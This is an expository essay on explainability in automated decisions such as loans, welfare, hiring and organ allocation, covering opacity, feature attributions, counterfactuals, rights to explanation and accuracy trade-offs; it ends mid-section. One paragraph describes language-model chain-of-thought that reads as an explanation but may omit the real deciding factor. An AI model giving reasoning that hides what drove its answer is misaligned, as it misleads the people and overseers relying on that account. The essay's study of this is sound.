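# Whether explainability is always desirable in automated decision-making

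## What makes an automated decision explainable or opaque?

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make a decision about a person, or to recommend one that a human then adopts or rejects. Lenders use it to grant or refuse credit, transplant services use it to rank patients waiting for an organ, and some American courts use it to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again if released on bail. The decision subject is the person the software decides about, and the decision-maker is the person or organisation that uses the system and answers for the result. A system is explainable to the extent that somebody can find out why it produced a given decision, and opaque to the extent that the people concerned do not understand how it works or never get to see it.

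Explainability and opacity are closer to relations between a system and a particular person than to properties of the software. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, treats opacity this way, so the same program can be opaque to a bank's customer but clear to the bank's programmer.

### Where opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell's widely used 2016 account traces opacity to three sources, and Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, restate it for automated decisions. One source is deliberate secrecy, where a company or state agency hides how its system works to protect a product or conceal what it is doing. The standard example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, counts a proprietary model as a black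 box even if its mathematics is simple. Müller calls this shallow opacity, because the institution could find out the reasons for a decision and share them if it chose to.

An automated decision can also be opaque because its audience lacks technical training. If a lender published all of its code, most applicants would learn little from it, because reading code is a specialist skill.

The last source of opacity is complexity. In machine learning, a procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until the outputs fit past data, and nobody writes down the decision rules. Engineers can inspect every number and still be unable to explain the decision in a way a person could follow. Müller adds a harder case, deep opacity, which even an expert's best efforts could not remove.

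Opacity can come from secrecy or from complexity, and a remedy for one may not fix the other. A court order to disclose a model ends the secrecy but doesn't make the model any simpler. The justifications for each also differ. A lender might hide a two-line formula to prevent gaming, in which applicants change what the system measures to get loans they don't merit, whereas a hospital might defend, on the grounds of accuracy, a scan-reading model that no one can understand.

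### A refused loan

Suppose that a lender scores applicants like this, with income and debt both in thousands, and approves anyone who reaches 650:

Score = 600 + 2 × income − 3 × debt

An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15 scores 600 + 80 − 45 = 635. The lender refuses her.

The formula is an interpretable model because it is simple enough for a person to follow directly. Rudin doubts that interpretability can have an all-purpose definition, since what people can follow varies by field, but interpretable models are usually limited in form, for example to a small number of inputs. Someone who has the formula needs no further explanation of it. Lundberg and Lee (2017) make the same point in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, where they call a simple model its own best explanation.

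Most applicants will never hold the formula, though, and will simply ask why. One common kind of answer is a feature attribution, which divides the result among the inputs ("features") and gives each a share. It needs something to compare the applicant with. Say that the average applicant has an income of 50 and a debt of 10, and so scores 670. Ours is 35 points below that. For a weighted sum such as this one, Lundberg and Lee's rule is to multiply each input's weight by its distance from the average:

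- income: 2 × (40 − 50) = −20
- debt: −3 × (15 − 10) = −15

The shares add up to the missing 35 points, as they should. But they depend heavily on the comparison, as Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) stress in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*. If we compare the same applicant with an imaginary person who has no income and no debt, and who therefore scores 600, income contributes +80 and debt −45. Both sets of figures are correct, but income has gone from the main factor against her to the only one in her favour, although neither the formula nor the refusal has changed.

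The other common answer is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed it in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* to help people understand a decision about them, contest it, or get a better one next time. Our applicant is 15 points short, so she would have got the loan with 5 less debt, with 7.5 more income, or with a mixture such as 3 less debt and 3 more income. Wachter and colleagues consider the smallest sufficient change ideal, but they accept that a range of alternatives is often more useful, since some people can pay off a debt but cannot get a raise.

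The attribution against the average gives more weight to income, while the counterfactuals show that a smaller change to her debt than to her income would reverse the decision. These results are consistent because the attribution measures how she differs from other applicants, and the counterfactuals measure how far she is from the decision threshold.

These statements are exact because the model is simple. Each thousand of debt lowers the score by 3 points, regardless of who owes it or what they earn, so if owing 5 thousand less is enough, owing 6 thousand less is too. People tend to assume that all models behave this way. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a 32-year-old whose bank advises her to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She plans to save for two years,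 and assumes that being 34 by then will make no difference and that a larger balance could never hurt. With a complex model, either assumption may be false, and she couldn't tell from the bank's advice.

### Explaining a model that nobody can read

When a model is too complex to follow, people usually rely on a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the decision by approximating what the model did. A method called LIME fits a small linear model to the opaque one around a single case and reports the small model's weights. Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, a way of dividing credit among players in game theory. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) illustrates the Shapley value with a shared taxi. If Alice books first, the ride costs $10, and Bob's joining adds another $10. If Bob books first, it costs $15, and Alice's joining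 adds $5. Averaging over the two orders gives Alice a share of $7.50 and Bob $12.50. SHAP treats a model's inputs as the passengers and averages the difference each one makes to the output as it joins the others. In the loan formula, every order gives the same answer, so one multiplication per input was enough.

Counterfactual explanations are simpler to produce because anyone who can run the model can change its inputs and see whether the decision changes, without access to its internals.

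Rudin thinks the distinction between an interpretable model and a post-hoc explanation matters a great deal. She argues that if an explanation matched an opaque model perfectly, one could discard the model and use the explanation instead. So if the model really is too complex to understand, any explanation that approximates it must be wrong somewhere. A later section discusses how often and how badly these errors mislead people. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the decision.

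Many large language models, the systems behind chatbots, write out intermediate steps before they give an answer. This practice is called chain-of-thought, and the text it produces reads much like an explanation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that 217 of 1,000 recent papers using the technique based methods or safety claims on treating the text as an explanation. They argue that the text is faithful only if the written steps make a difference to the answer, the answer depends on them, and no important cause is missing. They also ask that the reasoning meet ordinary standards such as logical correctness. Suppose a lender gives a loan application to a language model, which writes "her debt is high for her income" and recommends refusal. If replacing that sentence with its opposite would leave the recommendation unchanged, the sentence made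 no difference to it. If the applicant's postcode was the deciding factor and the text never mentions postcodes, the text is incomplete, however sensible it looks.

### Whom the explanation is for

Whether a reason explains something depends on the context in which the question is asked. Besold and Uckelman use the example of asking why a certain car is red. It may be equally correct to answer that the car reflects light of a certain wavelength, that somebody painted it, or that the dealer had no other colour in stock, but the answer that explains the colour in a physics lesson is different from the one that explains it in a showroom. By the same standard, "the algorithm said no" is a reason for a refused loan, but it explains very little.

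Different people need different explanations of a refused loan. The applicant wants to know what to change, or whether she has grounds to complain. The loan officer wants to know whether to override the score, perhaps because the applicant's debt is about to be paid off. A developer wants to know whether the weight on debt is a sound estimate or an accident of old data. An auditor wants the pattern over thousands of applicants, which no explanation of a single refusal can supply, however faithful. "You needed 5 less debt" is a good answer for the applicant but nearly useless to the others. In medicine, *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) similarly observes that a radiologist needs the visual features behind a diagnosis, other physicians need its interpretation, and a developer needs the weights inside the model.

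The different audiences for an explanation can have conflicting interests. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, point out that a loan applicant wants to learn how to lower her risk score, while the lender may fear that she will use what she learns to game the system. The people who get explanations in practice may also not be the ones that those calling for explanations have in mind. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) reports, from interviews with organisations, that engineers and data scientists were the main users of explanations of individual outputs, which they used to check models before release. The organisations seldom showed these explanations to the people affected.

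### What moved a decision and what justifies it

Someone who asks "Why was I refused?" may want to know what motivated the decision or what justifies it. Babic and colleagues illustrate the difference with a man who suspects that he has a blood-borne disease. He donates blood because he knows that the transfusion service will test it, which is less trouble than seeing his doctor. This motivating reason fully explains what he did but does not justify it, because he put other people at risk for his own convenience. A justifying reason, which philosophers also call "normative", counts in favour of an act by some standard, whether or not it motivated anyone.

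The arithmetic of the loan score shows what moved the decision, but not whether a lender ought to weigh debt at 3 points per thousand or set the cutoff at 650. Müller holds that people who ask a system "why?" usually want the decision justified, and that seems right for most refusals that hurt.

Babic and colleagues lean towards judging a decision by whether good reasons support it, regardless of what motivated it. Their model is the appeal court, where a judge reviews the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion and does not look for hidden motives. They make an exception for evidence of a bribe, which is awkward for their view because motives can matter in other cases too. A lender could produce a respectable justification for refusing a loan when the real reason was the applicant's ethnicity. The motivating reason is then part of what makes the decision wrong, so a justification that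 ignores it does not address the complaint.

### When a decision is morally loaded

It matters little why an app recommends a restaurant. Müller compares such outputs with a declined credit card and a donor organ that goes to another patient. A decision is morally loaded when it affects someone's life, liberty, health or fair share, or when it requires weighing competing moral claims. Organ allocation does both. Babic and colleagues suggest that a defensible way to rank patients might consider how badly each needs the kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and how many years of good life it would bring, while excluding race and religion whatever the consequences. Some of these choices are tragic because any decision will fail somebody with a real claim.

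Loaded decisions also raise the question of who is to blame. A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm and no one seems to be the right person to hold responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this gap in *The responsibility gap* (2004), arguing that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot cover learning machines whose behaviour their makers can no longer predict.

### What the dispute is about

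Almost everyone agrees that explanations are sometimes good. Our applicant is better off knowing about the 5 thousand of debt. The dispute is over whether explanations should be required everywhere, and the people who want more of them want different things, so an argument that refutes one position may not apply to the others. Wachter and colleagues come close to a universal demand. They want decision-makers to give counterfactuals for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, whether or not a human is involved and whether or not the effects are serious. A lender could meet this demand with a model that no one understands. Rudin demands interpretable models, which is a much stricter requirement, but only for high-stakes decisions. Babic and colleagues think decision subjects are owed a justification rather than an explanation, although they too favour simple models for critical decisions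 where such models are adequate.

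## Why might people be owed an explanation?

An explanation can benefit someone without that person having a right to it. Taylor (2023) argues in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* that a right exists only if the benefit is large enough to justify the burden on whoever must provide it. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, whose framing Taylor adopts, made a similar point in an interview with Stanford HAI, an AI institute. She said that if healthcare is a right, a society may leave someone without it only when the alternative is very costly. Withholding something that is merely a benefit takes much less justification.

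### Planning and speaking up for oneself

Vredenburgh makes the most developed case for a right to an explanation. *The Right to Explanation* (2022) opens with Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which the police arrest Josef K. without telling him the charge and the state executes him a year later. He cannot obey rules he doesn't know, or defend himself against an accusation nobody will state. Her real example is Washington, D.C., which introduced a complex, proprietary model to rate its teachers in 2009 and used the ratings in deciding whom to fire. The teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain.

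Vredenburgh's name for what these people lacked is informed self-advocacy. It covers having a say in an institution's rules, adapting one's behaviour to them, and getting mistakes put right. Her argument runs as follows:

1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy wherever an institution has power over them and they cannot realistically avoid it.
2. Opaque decision-making threatens that interest.
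3. Explanations protect the interest better than the alternatives do.
4. Decision-makers can provide explanations at a cost that nobody could reasonably reject.
5. A protection that meets these conditions is a right.

Therefore, people subject to such institutions have a right to explanation.

The first premise limits the right to institutions people cannot easily avoid, such as the courts or, for those poor enough, the welfare office. Vredenburgh adds private institutions that distribute goods people can hardly do without, including many lenders and employers. The right does not cover low-stakes decisions. The argument also applies to decisions made without computers, since a bureaucracy with secret rules threatens the same interest.

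One might doubt the third premise, because information that is easier to provide is sometimes enough. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skill service jobs, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father filed a discrimination complaint on that evidence alone. Vredenburgh replies that Behm's father was a retired lawyer, whereas most people who learn that a test or a credit score kept them from getting a job don't know what the employer took the score to measure, or whether it measures it well. To object, they need to know the rule and the reasons behind it. That seems right for people who act alone. It is less clear where a regulator investigates on everyone's behalf, because experts can often build a case from evidence.

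Vredenburgh has fairly general explanations in mind. People who want to influence or challenge a rule need to know the rule and the main reasons for it, while those who want to plan need to know the rule and some facts about what produces the results it rewards. Our loan applicant would learn that the lender scores income and debt, why it considers them relevant, and what generally helps people to repay. She might not learn that 5 thousand less debt would have got her the loan, which is the kind of statement Wachter and colleagues want lenders to provide.

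The fourth premise faces a dilemma because a simple explanation may be too crude to use, while a detailed one helps only experts. Tailoring an explanation to each person would burden the decision-maker too much. Vredenburgh proposes keeping explanations to general rules and providing free expert help, much as welfare offices assign caseworkers. When Indiana tried automating its welfare decisions, claimants received denial notices citing "failure to cooperate". Previously, they could have phoned a caseworker to find out which signature was missing.

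Her best evidence that general rules can be enough comes from Australia, where the government used an algorithm to detect overpaid welfare. It spread each claimant's yearly income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a seasonal worker earns $26,000 in one half of the year and claims benefits in the other. The algorithm would assign her $1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, and the government could then demand back money that was rightly hers. After campaigners publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without an explanation of their own case.

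But that algorithm was simple enough to describe in a sentence, and a model with millions of learned numbers has no comparable description to publish. Vredenburgh suggests publishing the rules of a simpler model that imitates the complex one, but she also holds that false explanations are useless or harmful, and an imitation will be false in places. She accepts that the right therefore forbids using an opaque system when the stakes are high, the system distributes harms or entitlements, and people have no chance to understand how to comply with its rules. Where a system distributes benefits, such as a chance at a job, she tolerates rougher explanations so long as all the candidates are equally well placed.

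Cordasco and Véliz argue in a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics* that self-advocacy cannot by itself support a general right to explanation, although legality, fairness or trust may still require explanations in particular settings. An explanation useful for self-advocacy, they say, must be true and open to independent checking. But in some settings nobody can state the right criteria in advance, and the decision-maker has to discover them. Requiring true and checkable explanations in those settings would, they argue, make decisions worse. Their objection applies more strongly to hiring, where employers are often unsure what makes a good employee, than to welfare, where legislators set the criteria in advance.

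### Autonomy

In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen (2022) uses fewer premises to argue that opacity in life-changing decisions undermines autonomy. To explain an outcome is to identify its causes, and whoever knows the causes has some idea how to influence the outcome. An opaque system therefore hides ways of influencing its decisions. Vaassen takes autonomy to be the ability to effectively shape one's life by one's own plans, and people lack that ability when they cannot see what goes into life-changing decisions about them.

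This argument is strong because it still applies when the system is improved. A college's admissions model could be accurate and unbiased, and a second, independent system could review every refusal, but a sixteen-year-old hoping for a place would still not know whether to spend the next year on mathematics, music or volunteering. She needs to know before she applies, so reasons given after a refusal would come too late. A human committee with secret criteria would leave her in the same position, and Vaassen counts it as an advantage that his argument holds machines and people to the same standard.

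The argument looks weaker where people cannot change the deciding factor, as when a patient ranks low for a kidney because of her age. Taylor thinks information can support autonomy even then. Someone whose insurer rejects a claim because of an existing illness can look for another insurer, or vote for a different health policy. Castro and Rubel (2020), in *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, go further and argue that respect for autonomy includes giving people enough information to interpret the world and their own place in it. On that view, the patient has a claim to know why she ranks low even if she can do nothing with the answer, but her claim seems weaker than the sixteen-year-old's.

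### Contesting a decision

People also want explanations so that they can get a wrong decision overturned. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish this aim from recourse, which means changing a future decision, for example by paying off debt, and from justification, which concerns whether anyone should use the model at all. They call a decision contestable when the decision subject has information she can use to demand that the decision-maker revoke it. The information has to show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, but it need not prove that an error occurred.

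Counterfactual explanations can sometimes meet that standard. Suppose the lender recorded our applicant's debt as 15 thousand when she owed 10 thousand. The lender tells her that she would have got the loan with 5 thousand less debt. She can reply that her debt is already that low, and that her true score is 600 + 80 − 30 = 650, just enough for the loan. If the lender had instead told her that she needed 7.5 thousand more income, which is equally true of the recorded data, she would have had no reason to suspect a mistake.

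Huang and Grote describe two further grounds for contesting a decision, one of which is discrimination. A statement such as "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" gives a rejected candidate a strong case on its own. The statement that a better personality score would have got Behm an interview is necessary but not sufficient, because he must also show that his illness lowered the score and that it had little bearing on the work.

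The other ground is that a generally sound pattern does not fit the person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue for Yaojun, a vegan, but would not have predicted it if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron causes fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. Even if the model is right about 95% of patients, he has good reason to think he is among the other 5%, though he will see this only if he knows a fair amount of medicine.

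Every refusal has many true counterfactuals, and the ones that help someone contest a decision are rarely the ones that help them plan. Planning requires factors the person can change, while evidence of discrimination usually concerns factors they can't, such as race or age. Testing those factors one at a time can miss discrimination. A model might reject a Black woman whom it would also have rejected as a white woman or a Black man, but would have accepted as a white man. With three protected characteristics and one alternative value for each, there are 7 combinations to test, and with ten there are 1,023. A decision-maker with something to hide can also choose to give a true but harmless counterfactual.

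Huang and Grote propose letting decision subjects put their own "what if" questions to the model, with the help of a case worker. Behm could ask about the personality test and then about his race, instead of learning that a doctorate would have got him the job. Decision-makers would have to limit the number of questions, since enough answers could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private data about others. The case worker would therefore help people choose which questions to ask. Huang and Grote compare her to a doctor whose patient has unexplained headaches. The patient knows his own life but not which parts of it are relevant. A case worker who heard about Behm's diagnosis and his good record in earlier jobs would know to ask about the test.

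This proposal is sensible but takes a lot of work, and much of the appeal of counterfactuals was that they were easy to provide. It also assumes a fully automated decision. If a human makes the final choice, the decision subject must also find out what that person did with the model's output. Huang and Grote acknowledge that clerical errors have a simpler remedy. The lender can show our applicant the record and ask whether her debt is correct.

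### Respect

The arguments so far depend on what a person can do with an explanation. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Behrends, Basl and Grant look instead at how the decision-maker treats that person. They argue that decision-makers owe decision subjects duties of consideration, which cover what decision-makers ought to know and how they ought to act. Using an automated system sometimes violates these duties, and the violation counts heavily against opaque systems.

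Suppose a lender refuses our applicant because of a model that the lender doesn't understand. She might complain that nobody there considered her case, even if she has no plans to reapply and no error to correct. The other arguments don't cover this complaint. But it seems to call mainly for the lender to understand the model. A loan officer who knows the formula, checks that it suits the applicant and keeps it to himself may have given her proper consideration, but she is no better able to plan or complain. Respect also does not always require understanding. Doctors prescribe some treatments without anyone fully knowing how they work, and patients do not usually take this as an insult.

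In *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, Kim and Routledge (2021) base the right on trust between businesses and the people they deal with, and treat informed consent as an assurance of that trust. Their argument could cover customers who choose to deal with a company, whom Vredenburgh's first premise leaves out. It fits less well where no one asks for consent, as when a court assesses a defendant.

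### Can automated systems give the reasons people want?

Taylor agrees that explanations could help people to protect their autonomy and to judge whether a system is unfair or socially harmful, but she doubts that automated systems can provide good enough explanations. Suppose that a bank refuses someone a mortgage because she lacks a long loan history. She can use that explanation to work out what to change. But to judge whether the refusal was fair, she needs to know why loan history matters. A long history might be a sign of responsible borrowing, or it might merely correlate with wealth, in which case the bank is favouring the rich.

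Taylor believes that explaining a decision requires a reason, in the sense in which people have reasons for what they do, and that a machine has none. She compares asking a system for its reasons to blaming a tree for dropping a branch on a car. With complex systems, she adds, it may be impossible even to identify the factors that made the difference. She also argues that a serious right to explanation would subject banks, hospitals and governments to far more scrutiny than bank managers ever faced. She recommends judging systems by their outcomes. If a lending model consistently favours the rich, that is enough to object to it, however it works internally.

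Taylor's point about reasons is correct about the machine. But people at the bank chose to use the model, decided what it should predict and selected its inputs, and they can be asked why they made those choices. Taylor discusses these second-hand reasons and objects that companies usually keep them secret. That is an argument for making companies disclose their reasons, but it does not show that a right to them is impossible. Vredenburgh's version of the right covers reasons of this kind, since she wants to know what favours a rule rather than what motivated a particular decision. Alternatively, Buijsman (2026) argues in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that what matters is whether someone can explain the final decision, so an official may consult an opaque system if she can give her own reasons without relying on it.

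Taylor admits it is unclear how well information about outcomes can protect autonomy. Our applicant would not learn what to do about her debt from an audit showing that the lender treats men and women alike.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no right to one. They examine three versions of the right: a right to have a particular bureaucratic decision explained, a right based on public reason (the principle that governments must justify their rules on terms that citizens could share), and a right to a general explanation of a whole automated system. They argue that these rights are superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what people want from them. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar areas of science policy.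 They concede that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support anything as weighty as a right.

The case of the applicant with the wrongly recorded debt supports their view, because a copy of her record would help her more than an explanation. The Australian welfare scheme counts against it, because one bad assumption produced many mistaken demands for money, and a general explanation of the system let people see why. Explanations may still be owed even if mistakes are rare. Every convicted person should be able to appeal, even if most convictions are sound, because nobody knows beforehand which verdicts are wrong. This argument works only if the protection doesn't cost too much, so the disagreement comes back to Vredenburgh's premise about cost. Huang and Grote object that Taylor's proposal and Karlan and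 Kugelberg's both give the individual no role, but they don't say how much cost is tolerable.

### Are people any less opaque?

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that humans could not meet the standard of explanation demanded of machines. People are often wrong about why they made a decision, and they invent plausible reasons afterwards. We accept those reasons from judges and employers, so it would be a double standard to reject similar ones from a machine.

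Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, calls this the equal opacity argument and traces much of its support to experiments on "choice blindness". In one, Petter Johansson and colleagues showed participants two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They then used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Most participants didn't notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected.

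Peters accepts these findings but notes that when the experimenters offered the same pairs again, participants tended to choose the face they had given reasons for, rather than the one they had originally picked. In another study, people rated a political statement, and the experimenters tried to mislead some of them into thinking they had endorsed the opposite view. Many missed the deception, and their changed attitudes lasted at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons. Peters concludes that stating a reason commits people to acting on it, partly because others criticise them if they don't. A recruiter who says she rejected someone for lack of experience will find it awkward to hire an equally inexperienced candidate the next day.

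A person who cites age to explain a decision would feel some pressure to make age count in later cases. A separate program that explains an opaque model has no such effect on the model. Peters gives the example of a system that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, while its explainer, misled by a correlation in the data, cites age. The explanation stays false until a programmer corrects it.

This difference is real, but it helps later candidates more than the one who asked. If the recruiter's motive was prejudice, the rejected candidate still received a false explanation, however faithfully the recruiter applies her stated rule from then on. The experiments also show people becoming consistent with reasons that a researcher tricked them into giving, so they are evidence that people commit to their stated reasons, not that they know their real ones. The experiments involved faces and political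 statements rather than hiring. An outsider also rarely sees enough of a recruiter's decisions to notice that she is being inconsistent. Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than automated ones, and in 2022 he knew of no study that had compared how well the two kinds of explanation predict later decisions.

The contrast is less clear for newer language models that write out reasons before they answer. Those reasons may influence the answer, unlike reasons produced by a separate explainer, but the model will not necessarily apply them to the next applicant. An institution can commit itself in the way Peters describes, whatever software it uses. For example, if a lender announces that it refuses people for excessive debt, customers and journalists can hold it to that.

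Even if the equal opacity argument succeeded, it would show only that machines and people should meet the same standard, which could still be a high one. Vredenburgh would also ask secretive officials for explanations.

### Which decisions carry a right?

The case for a right to an explanation is strongest where an institution punishes people or withholds something they are entitled to. Someone facing a fine or the loss of welfare has to be able to comply with the rules, and the institution can usually state them easily because it needed them before it made the decision. She can claim the rule, the reasons for it and help in using both, which is less than a full account of how a model processed her data. She also needs somewhere to take her complaint because, as Vredenburgh notes, she cannot use an explanation to overturn a refusal of benefits if there is no appeals process.

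Loans come close to this where people depend on credit and have few lenders to choose from. For jobs and college places, Vaassen identifies a large benefit, but whether it justifies a right to an explanation depends on how much worse selection would become if selectors had to explain their decisions. A single rejection also matters less when applicants can try other employers, and it may be enough to demand an explanation only once a suspicious pattern appears.

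The argument from contesting errors supports a right to challenge individual decisions of any of these kinds. An explanation can help people do so, but sometimes, as with the misrecorded debt, something else would help more. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, think that an account of why a decision is correct would be more useful for both challenging decisions and planning than an account of how the algorithm works. The argument from respect covers any serious decision about a person, but it provides a strong reason against opacity that other reasons can outweigh.

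The case for a right to an explanation applies least well to medical diagnosis. A patient waiting for a scan result mainly wants it to be correct, and she isn't trying to comply with a rule or compete for a place. An explanation could still help her notice that the model had overlooked something about her, as one helped Yaojun. But if a less explainable model would detect more tumours, using it may be in her interest.

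## How much accuracy is lost by requiring a model that people can understand?

The patient waiting for her scan has reason to prefer the less explainable model only if it is more accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must trade off, though many people assume they do. The evidence mostly supports her for the kind of data that lenders and welfare offices hold, but it is harder to say whether she is right about scans.

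### Why simplicity can cost accuracy, and why it often doesn't

Suppose debt is a strong sign of future default among people with irregular work but a weak one among people with permanent jobs. Our lender's formula takes off 3 points per thousand of debt regardless of who owes it. Any single weight will be too harsh on people with permanent jobs or too lenient on those with irregular work. A model that can weight debt differently for each type of job avoids this mistake.

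More generally, simple models are a subset of the models a lender could use. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes nested families of models. Linear models, such as the loan formula, belong to the larger family of generalized additive models, which give each input its own curve and add up the results. The best model in a larger family can't be worse than the best in a smaller family it contains, because the larger family includes that model too.

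But nobody has the best model in a family. A lender has the one its software chose using limited past data, and a flexible model can learn coincidences in that data. If the only four borrowers from one street all defaulted, it may learn to refuse applicants from that street.

Rudin argues that in many problems a great many different models predict about equally well, so some of them are probably simple. One good reason to expect this is that inputs overlap. People with high incomes tend to have savings too, so a model that drops one of the two may lose little accuracy. Another is that much of what decides the outcome is missing from the data. A loan application can't include a divorce or illness that happens the following year, and this limits every model alike. Still, the argument shows only that a good simple model is likely to exist, and someone has to look for it in each case.

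### Tables of recorded facts

Most of the evidence concerns tabular data, where each row is a person or thing and each column is a recorded fact about them, such as debt. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an early finding by David Hand that simple models often achieved over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. More recently, researchers writing in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, compared simple and complex models on nearly 100 datasets and found that a more explainable model lost no accuracy on almost 70% of them.

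The loss of accuracy can be large on some datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) gives results for seven datasets, using a score from 0 to 1 that counts every outcome category equally. Its opaque benchmark was XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees. On one dataset, XGBoost scored 0.716 and logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, scored 0.701. On another, XGBoost scored 0.974 and logistic regression 0.358, but a single decision tree, which is also a simple model, scored 0.932, so most of the gap came from choosing the wrong simple model. On a third, the better of the two simple models scored 0.448, against XGBoost's 0.638.

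It is hard to know in advance which simple model will work best. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. When sorting cases into two classes, such as repaying or defaulting, no method consistently performed best, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which one would. An organisation that tries only one simple model and finds it inadequate has therefore not shown that it needs an opaque one.

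The choice of model can also matter much less than the choice of data. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, trained ten models to identify people who had had a heart attack, using a survey of 442,067 Americans. They measured how often a model ranks a random person who has had one above a random person who hasn't, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With all 39 inputs, every model scored about 0.89. Two of those inputs, a diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, often follow a heart attack and so are little use for screening. Removing them lowered every model's score by about 0.05, to between 0.8395 and 0.8440. An explainable boosting machine, which is an additive model with some paired inputs, scored 0.8430. A person can inspect that model curve by curve, though with 37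 inputs it is far harder to understand than the loan formula.

Some newer systems give each case its own simple rule. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) describes a system that uses an opaque model to find similar past cases, then fits a weighted sum that makes the prediction. Over 386 evaluations, this was on average 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the opaque model alone. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a system that predicts with a visible weighted average of past outcomes, and reports accuracy within 0.2% of an opaque model's on 55 datasets. These losses are small, but the systems remain partly opaque. Under the first system, our applicant could see her exact weights, but the next applicant might get different ones, and neither could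 tell why the opaque model matched them with certain past borrowers.

### The same gap by two measures

The apparent size of the loss also depends on the measure. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested seven kinds of model on two public-policy tasks. One was to predict which of 1,044 Portuguese students would fail, so that a school could offer them tutoring. The other was to predict which of 21,613 houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide which to inspect.

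In both tasks, the best opaque and best interpretable models differed by less than one percentage point in overall accuracy. But the assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses, so they cared most about accuracy on the houses the model ranked highest. The best opaque model was right for 85% of those houses and the best interpretable one for 78%, so using the interpretable model would mean about seven more wasted visits in every hundred. For the students, both kinds of model scored 77% on this measure.

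Bell and colleagues also tested whether people understood the interpretable models better than the opaque ones. They recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property, and showed each of them one opaque and one interpretable model, with a list of the features that mattered most overall. Participants had to predict a model's output for a given student or house, and name its most important feature. They did no better with the interpretable models, and found them more confusing. Many who were shown a decision tree named the feature at the top, whether or not it was the most important.

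These were short online tasks, and the wording of the question about features confused some participants. Auditors also do much more with a model than predict one output. Even so, a decision-maker could give up accuracy for an interpretable model and find that staff understand it no better.

### Images, free text and language models

Whoever compiled a table has already done much of the work of extracting meaningful facts. An entry such as "Debt: 15" means something by itself, but the brightness of one pixel in a scan does not. A tumour can appear anywhere in the scan, at any size, so a short rule about particular pixels would be useless. The model has to build its own features from thousands of pixels, and people struggle to read those features. Free text is similar because a word's meaning depends on the words around it, as with "late" and "never late" in a job reference.

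*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that deep neural networks, which learn features in many layers, generally perform best where data are plentiful, but that additive models remain competitive on tabular data. Rudin's argument could still apply to images and text, since many different networks may perform equally well, but it is less likely that any of them is simple enough for a person to follow. For example, nobody has a list of rules for interpreting job applications that works as well as a large language model.

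A hospital could use an opaque network only to measure things a doctor can check, such as the width of a lump, and then apply a readable rule to the measurements. This helps if the measurements include the information needed for the diagnosis. If the network detects tumours from patterns that no one has a name for, the rule will not be able to use those patterns.

### Deciding when a kidney should skip the queue

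Nearly 30% of the kidneys that American surgeons recover from dead donors are never transplanted. The organisation responsible for a kidney offers it to patients in order of priority, and the kidney deteriorates with each refusal. If staff expect too many refusals, they can offer it out of sequence to someone likely to accept quickly. That may save the kidney but bypasses patients with higher priority.

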